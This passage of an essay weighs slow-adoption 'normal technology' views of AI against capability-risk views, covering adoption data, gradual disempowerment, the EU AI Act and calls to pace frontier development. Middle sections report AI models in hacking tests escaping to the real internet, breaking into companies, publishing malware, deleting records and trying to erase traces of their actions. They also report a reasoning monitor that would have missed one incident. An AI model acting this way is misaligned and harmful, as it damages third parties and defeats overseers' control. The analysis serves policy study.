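Science seems to have a similar problem. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and research funders.

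A laboratory can make more discoveries even as its backlog grows. Suppose it can test ten hypotheses a year, and AI increases the number it thinks of from 12 to 24. The backlog now grows by 14 a year instead of two, but if the laboratory chooses the best ten from the longer list, it will make more discoveries with the same equipment. The survey measured hours and backlogs, not discoveries, and the scientists estimated their own time savings. Google, whose researchers ran the study with MIT FutureTech, sells AI.

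### Language models as a social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell argues in *Understanding AI as a social technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor explain why AI's effects might be slow but say less about what those effects will be. In May 2026, he and the statistician Cosma Shalizi developed an alternative in *AI as Social Technology*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define a social technology as a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people. Markets and bureaucracies are older examples.

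The idea builds on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a 2025 article in *Science* by Farrell and colleagues, including Alison Gopnik and James Evans. They point out that large societies rely on simplified summaries. A price condenses what many buyers and sellers know and want, and an election result condenses the opinions of millions of voters. These summaries lose information, but nobody could coordinate a whole economy or country without them. Farrell and colleagues argue that a language model similarly condenses the enormous body of text that people have written. A user who asks it for advice draws on the work of thousands of authors, although they seem to be talking only to a machine.

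Farrell and Shalizi prefer to study how language models change the institutions they enter. They consider it a mistake to think of the models as agents in the making, with goals of their own. At software companies, for example, engineers used to read one another's code, which caught errors and spread knowledge. Automated reviewers now do much of that work, and a count of pull requests doesn't show how this change affects the spread of knowledge.

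The description fits a model trained only to predict text better than it fits today's agents. Developers also reward models for correct answers, and there was no existing proof that VP ≠ VNP for a model to summarise. Farrell and Shalizi's account of how AI can reorganise institutions would still be useful if they were wrong about agents. It also suggests why adoption may be slow. An organisation that replaces one way of summarising the world with another has to decide whose judgement counts, and some members will lose influence.

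### The case for augmenting people

In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) object to the goal of building machines that outperform people and work without them. They argue that it wastes people's strengths and concentrates decisions among a few engineers. Their example is Microsoft's investment of a billion dollars in OpenAI, which then had about 150 employees. They would rather fund tools that help people think and cooperate, and they cite Wikipedia, the personal computer and Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy as successes.

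Siddarth and colleagues' economic evidence concerns automation in general. New technology displaces workers from some tasks and creates new tasks that need them. In the United States these effects roughly balanced from 1947 to 1987, and workers' share of national income held steady. Displacement then accelerated, fewer new tasks appeared and workers' share fell. Siddarth and colleagues blame this mainly on a shift towards technology that replaces labour, though they list other causes, including weaker regulation and the growing market power of large companies. Most of the decline came before modern AI, so it can only serve as a warning about what AI might do.

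Demirer and colleagues' estimate gives the case for augmentation some support that wasn't available in 2021. In the equal-weight example, once AI's output has doubled, increasing it further can raise the total by at most about 4%, while doubling what each person can do at the human stage would raise the total by 65%. As long as people remain the bottleneck, a tool that helps them review code well is worth more than one that writes code faster, but this argument fails if AI can take over the reviewing too.

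### Why AI might spread faster than earlier technologies

Critics of the normal-technology view can point to how quickly people have adopted AI. More than a billion people use it, about four years after ChatGPT's release. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most earlier technologies.

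Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a company can now release a product to hundreds of millions of people overnight, whereas families once had to save up for a computer. This removes one delay, but people still need time to change how they work. Quick release also makes AI's spread feel faster than it is, because everyone has to keep deciding whether to use it. They note that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

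That last example can be used against their argument. When GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically, use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. An awkward menu had caused part of what looked like a slow change in human habits, and a better product fixed that part at once.

A more serious objection is that AI can do the work of adoption. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent can rewrite old software, train staff and draft the documents a regulator requires. At the software company, human review was a bottleneck for only a few months before automated review took over much of it. In the drug example, suppose two of the remaining seven years go on paperwork, data analysis and recruiting patients. If AI did all of that instantly as well, development would take five years, and the speed-up would be a factor of 2 instead of 1.4.

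Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI are outside the AI system, and should be. Someone has to be legally responsible for a diagnosis, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes five years. Their argument is convincing where the delay comes from the human body or from a law that officials won't change, but less so where the obstacle is a large amount of office work, which AI is getting better at.

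Critics can add that slow institutions will lose to faster competitors. According to He and colleagues, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. If AI gives one firm a large advantage, its rivals have to copy it or lose customers, and governments may feel the same pressure from other countries. But many institutions have no competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost. They also argue that in law and in science, competition can waste the gains from AI. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, the court is busier and neither side is better off.

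*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects on different grounds, arguing that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, not AI, and that a gradual change can still be unprecedented. It largely accepts that institutions are slow and agrees that the labour market may still be recognisable in 2035. The objection is right, and it limits what the evidence on adoption can show. Even if AI takes 40 years to spread, it could eventually do every job, which electricity never could. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict that far ahead. They compare doing so to trying to foresee computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

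### Data that would decide the question

If capability sets the pace, AI's effects should jump soon after each better model comes out, but if people and organisations set it, the effects should depend mostly on how long they have been adapting. The two software studies offer tentative and conflicting evidence. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains followed the timing of major model launches. The study by He and colleagues found that the gains grew with each developer's accumulated use. It couldn't distinguish the effects of three successive models, partly because the company's records didn't show which model each developer was using.

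An experiment could separate the two explanations. A large company could randomly assign some teams the newest model without changing how they work, and give other teams last year's model along with training, time to practise and a redesigned review process. The researchers would count finished products that customers use, because Demirer and colleagues showed how misleading a count of code can be. If the teams with the newest model clearly did better, that would count against Narayanan and Kapoor, even though they would expect institutions to matter least in software.

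The most useful figures for the wider economy would be the share of working hours that involve AI, growth in output per hour, and the time new drugs spend in trials. Regulated fields are the hardest test for people who expect AI to overcome every obstacle. If trials became much shorter before regulators changed the rules, AI would have removed a bottleneck that Kapoor and colleagues think only institutions can remove. The normal-technology view would have passed its most important test if drug companies had far more promising molecules but trials took as long as ever until the rules changed.

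## Whether capability is dangerous before deployment, and what to regulate

The main objection to putting deployment first is that slow adoption gives no protection against a system that does damage before anyone adopts it. An AI company has a new model for weeks or months before its customers do. During that time its staff test the model, often with the safeguards switched off, and may use it in their own research. A thief could also copy the model's weights. In 2026, testing alone led to break-ins at real companies.

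### Break-ins during tests

In July an intruder broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's AI software. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) write in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* that the intruder was a model OpenAI had not yet released, though the break-in looked like the work of a sophisticated criminal group. OpenAI was testing how well the model could hack. Newport writes in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that the model tried to do well on the test by breaking into the company that stored the answers. PBS reported that hundreds of agents got out of the test environment and that some tried to delete records of what they had done.

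Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins by Claude models. The company later found a fourth, from January. In each case the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target computer. It was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error gave it access to the real internet.

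In the worst of these cases, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in the main public repository for Python. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

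Meta and Google had similar incidents. Newport reports that one of Meta's agents exploited a security flaw in another company's service. According to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), Google's model entered three companies' systems.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. Its *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise (about 8%). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a setup error can't explain this case.

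People who put deployment first could answer that connecting a model to the internet is already deployment, because someone has decided what the model can reach. This fits the broad definition used by Bengio and colleagues, which includes a developer's internal use. But many rules take effect only when a company releases a model, which would have been too late for Hugging Face.

### Misaligned models or negligent companies

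In July Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it revised that view, and it now says the models' conduct was misaligned, meaning not what their developers intended. It describes two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, in which it pursues a task even when this could cause harm.

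Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and varied the evidence it saw. Stronger evidence that the environment was real hardly changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown individual outputs from the incident without the earlier steps, they were much more likely to identify the outputs as coming from a real system. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It also believes that none of them would have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated from the internet.

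Newport, who doubts that superintelligence is possible, blames the people running the tests. He describes a hacking agent as a loop in which a program prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, reports the result and repeats. The model produces a plausible next step, which may not be an acceptable one. For example, it may suggest stealing the answers to a test, when a junior engineer asked to break into the test server would know that this defeats the purpose. Newport compares running such a loop unsupervised for days to strapping a weed trimmer to a dog, in which case the owner is at fault if the dog damages the neighbours' cars.

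Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, agrees that basic engineering practices would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. She adds that describing machines as having intentions benefits OpenAI, because it excuses the company and makes its products seem powerful. Newport also suspects that OpenAI's staff took risks because they saw the hacking test as a milestone on the way to superintelligence.

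The two explanations are compatible, since a company can be responsible for an accident that a better-behaved model would not have caused. Anthropic's later experiments show that the model matters. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The setup was the same for all three, so it can't explain the difference. The result also counts against Newport's view that further training is too crude to teach a model norms, although a 30% rate is still worrying. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet.

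Isolating tests and holding companies liable would solve the problem if it were only negligence. If the model's conduct also matters, the model is dangerous anywhere it is poorly isolated. Monitoring may not catch the danger either. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic is assessing its own products here, but it has also given METR wide access to investigate independently.

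### What a mistake can cost

The expected damage from a test can be written as

$$D = m \times a \times c$$

where m is the chance that someone sets up the test badly, a is the chance that the model then does something harmful, and c is the average damage if it does. Newport wants companies to reduce m, and Anthropic is trying to reduce a as well. But c tends to grow with capability. If better training cuts a from 80% to 30% while the next model can do three times as much damage, the expected damage goes up slightly, because 0.3 × 3 is 0.9.

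The AI Security Institute published strong evidence in December 2026 that c is rising. In April, according to the institute, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, called Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Zero Energy follows many of the practices security experts recommend, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

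The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

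Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and its safeguards were off. The result doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a company. But safeguards were also off in Anthropic's incidents, and a thief with the weights could try to remove the safeguards. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI launched it, so the model had this ability before any customer could use it.

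How dangerous a model is before release depends on what it can do. A model that can hack needs only a network connection and a badly chosen goal to cause harm, while one that designs drugs or reads mammograms does neither good nor harm until somebody acts on its output. The incidents therefore make a strong case for controlling dangerous abilities such as hacking before release, but a weaker one for treating capability in general as the danger.

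### Gradual disempowerment

Someone who thinks the main danger comes from deployment can still think that danger is large. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence over the world through ordinary adoption of AI, without any sudden jump in capability or any plot by machines.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence them by being needed, since companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI could do nearly all of this work better or more cheaply, both kinds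 of influence would weaken. A company or country that kept people in charge would fall behind its competitors, so the change could happen even if nobody wanted it.

People might not notice at first that they are losing economic influence, because they could be getting richer. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers. Suppose the economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60. If AI makes the economy ten times larger while the workers' share falls to 10%, they receive 100 units, two-thirds more than before, but control only a tenth of the economy's income. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

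They argue that a government living on taxes from AI companies might come to resemble states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and can more easily ignore what citizens want. For culture, they argue that harmful ideas have always needed human followers, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading an idea that people had abandoned.

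Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why people might be unable to reverse the process. First, the obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens rely for that income on a state that no longer needs them. Second, people lose their last resort against their rulers. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and rulers know it, but an automated security force might never refuse.

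Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes the feedback that makes matters worse but omits the feedback that would slow the process. People notice what is happening to them and fight back, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and when American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI in 2023. Jedlička notes that many workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

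This is a good objection to the idea that people would drift passively into powerlessness, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, employers would stop needing them. Resistance would be most effective early, while withdrawing labour still hurts employers, but it may be hard to persuade people to strike while most of them are getting richer.

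The comparison with oil states is also open to question. Norway was an established democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969 and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a huge income that doesn't come from citizens' work. But Norwegians still pay taxes and staff their own government and army.

Another objection is that AI systems which faithfully served their users would warn them that they were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each system could do what its user wants while competition still led society to an outcome nobody had chosen. That reply is convincing for a company, which can't safely ignore a cheaper method that its rivals use. It is less convincing within a country, because a government can impose the same rule on every competitor, as it does with a minimum wage, although nobody has that power over competing countries.

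The scenario also depends on capability, because it requires machines that can replace people in almost every role. Landgrebe and Smith would say that such machines will never exist. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring whether the process has begun, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and of major business decisions.

### Limits on models, rules on uses, and resilience

Governments can restrict models based on their capabilities, regulate how people use them, or build resilience, which is society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

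| Approach | Example | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits based on capability | Security requirements for any developer training a very powerful model | Accidents in testing, and theft | Capability is hard to measure in advance |
| Rules on uses | A right to have a person review a welfare debt | Bad decisions about individuals | Misses harm done before release |
| Resilience | Replacing vulnerable software, keeping backup systems | Attacks from any source, including ones nobody foresaw | Takes years, and some losses are permanent |

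The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates both models and uses. For models, it relies partly on the amount of computation used in training. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens would need about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the line. Operations are easy to count but are only a rough guide to capability. If better methods halved the computation needed, an equally capable model would fall under the threshold, although the European Commission can also designate a smaller model as risky.

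Developers of models above the threshold must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act has banned a few uses of AI since February 2025, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It sets stricter requirements, including human oversight, for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The rules on models are therefore in force more than a year before most of the rules on high-risk uses.

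The Act would probably not cover two of the cases already discussed. It generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, which may exempt a test like OpenAI's, though ordinary laws against hacking still apply. Its definition of AI also excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt might not count as AI. A law on automated decisions would protect welfare recipients better than one that applies only to programs classed as AI.

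### Who should have powerful models

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, limiting the number of people and companies that can obtain powerful models. Governments might do this through licences, export controls or a ban on publishing model weights. They think such limits would be very hard to enforce, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling. They also think the limits would make society more fragile. If millions of products depended on two or three companies' models, a single flaw could affect all of them, and those companies would have enormous power.

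Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model. A supplier and a fraudster could both ask a language model for the same polite email about an invoice, and the model has no way to distinguish them. An email filter can check the sender's address and the links, and it works whichever model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also want defenders to have powerful AI to find weaknesses in their own software before attackers do.

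People who want to slow development can reply that defence takes time. Someone with an unrestricted model can attack a network like Zero Energy in a day or two for a few hundred dollars, while a hospital may need years to replace old equipment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies might have to pace development so that society has time "to harden". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly calls for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

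A speed limit for all developers differs from a restriction on who may have a model because it needn't stop a small company from using existing models. The objection about concentrated power therefore has less force against a speed limit. But Amodei also supports export controls, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply to those.

Restricting access to the leading American models can only delay attackers. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If hospitals and power companies needed two years to secure their systems, restriction would cover at most the first year. Supporters of restriction therefore need resilience as much as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

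### Anthropic's training delay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete halt as impractical and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier.

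He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Both measures address dangers that arise before any customer has the model.

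Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay can be a real sacrifice for one company but make little difference to the field, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors haven't stopped.

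Critics had already questioned whether companies should set the pace themselves. Responding to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that earlier slowdowns were a good first step but the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserted, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

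Karpf and Adler make the stronger argument here. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals and makes the world only slightly safer. All the companies might prefer a slower race, but each has a reason to keep going unless it can check that the others have slowed too. Amodei concedes much of this by calling for legislation.

### Policies that work under both views

Secure testing is one policy worth adopting whether institutions set the pace of AI's effects or capability is dangerous in itself. Governments could require companies to isolate any test that runs without safeguards, or to monitor it continuously if it needs the internet. Newport could support this rule as a remedy for negligence, and Anthropic could support it as protection against misaligned conduct. The rule wouldn't limit who may have a model. It would make some tests less realistic, since testers sometimes need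 to learn what a model does online, but allowing monitored tests online reduces that problem. The UK institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

Companies should also have to report serious incidents and let in independent investigators. Anthropic's earliest known break-in happened in January, and the company didn't find it until August, after its first search had missed it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of evidence-gathering because it helps policymakers prepare for several possible futures, and Amodei wants every leading company to host outside evaluators.

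Stronger defences against hacking make sense even if AI progress stops tomorrow, because the models that solved Zero Energy already exist. Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

Rules that give people a human decision-maker and a right of appeal would help the victims of a scheme like Robodebt. These rules would also keep officials involved in government, which would preserve some of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose. Resilience alone would not be enough to deal with that loss, because a society can't recover if doing so requires the influence its people no longer have.

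A ban on publishing weights, or a pause lasting years, is much harder to justify in a way that holds under both views. Either measure would concentrate power and delay useful technology for little gain if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but refusing a long delay could be an irreversible mistake if its advocates are right.

Governments could narrow this disagreement by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger a slowdown. For example, developers might have to stop training larger models if one of their systems broke into a hardened network defended by a professional security team. People who doubt that AI will reach that point soon would expect the rule to be little burden, and people who expect it would get a slowdown when it happened. The test would have to be ready well before any model could pass it. Henry de Zoete, who runs the AI Security Institute, said his staff had expected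 Zero Energy to last much longer.
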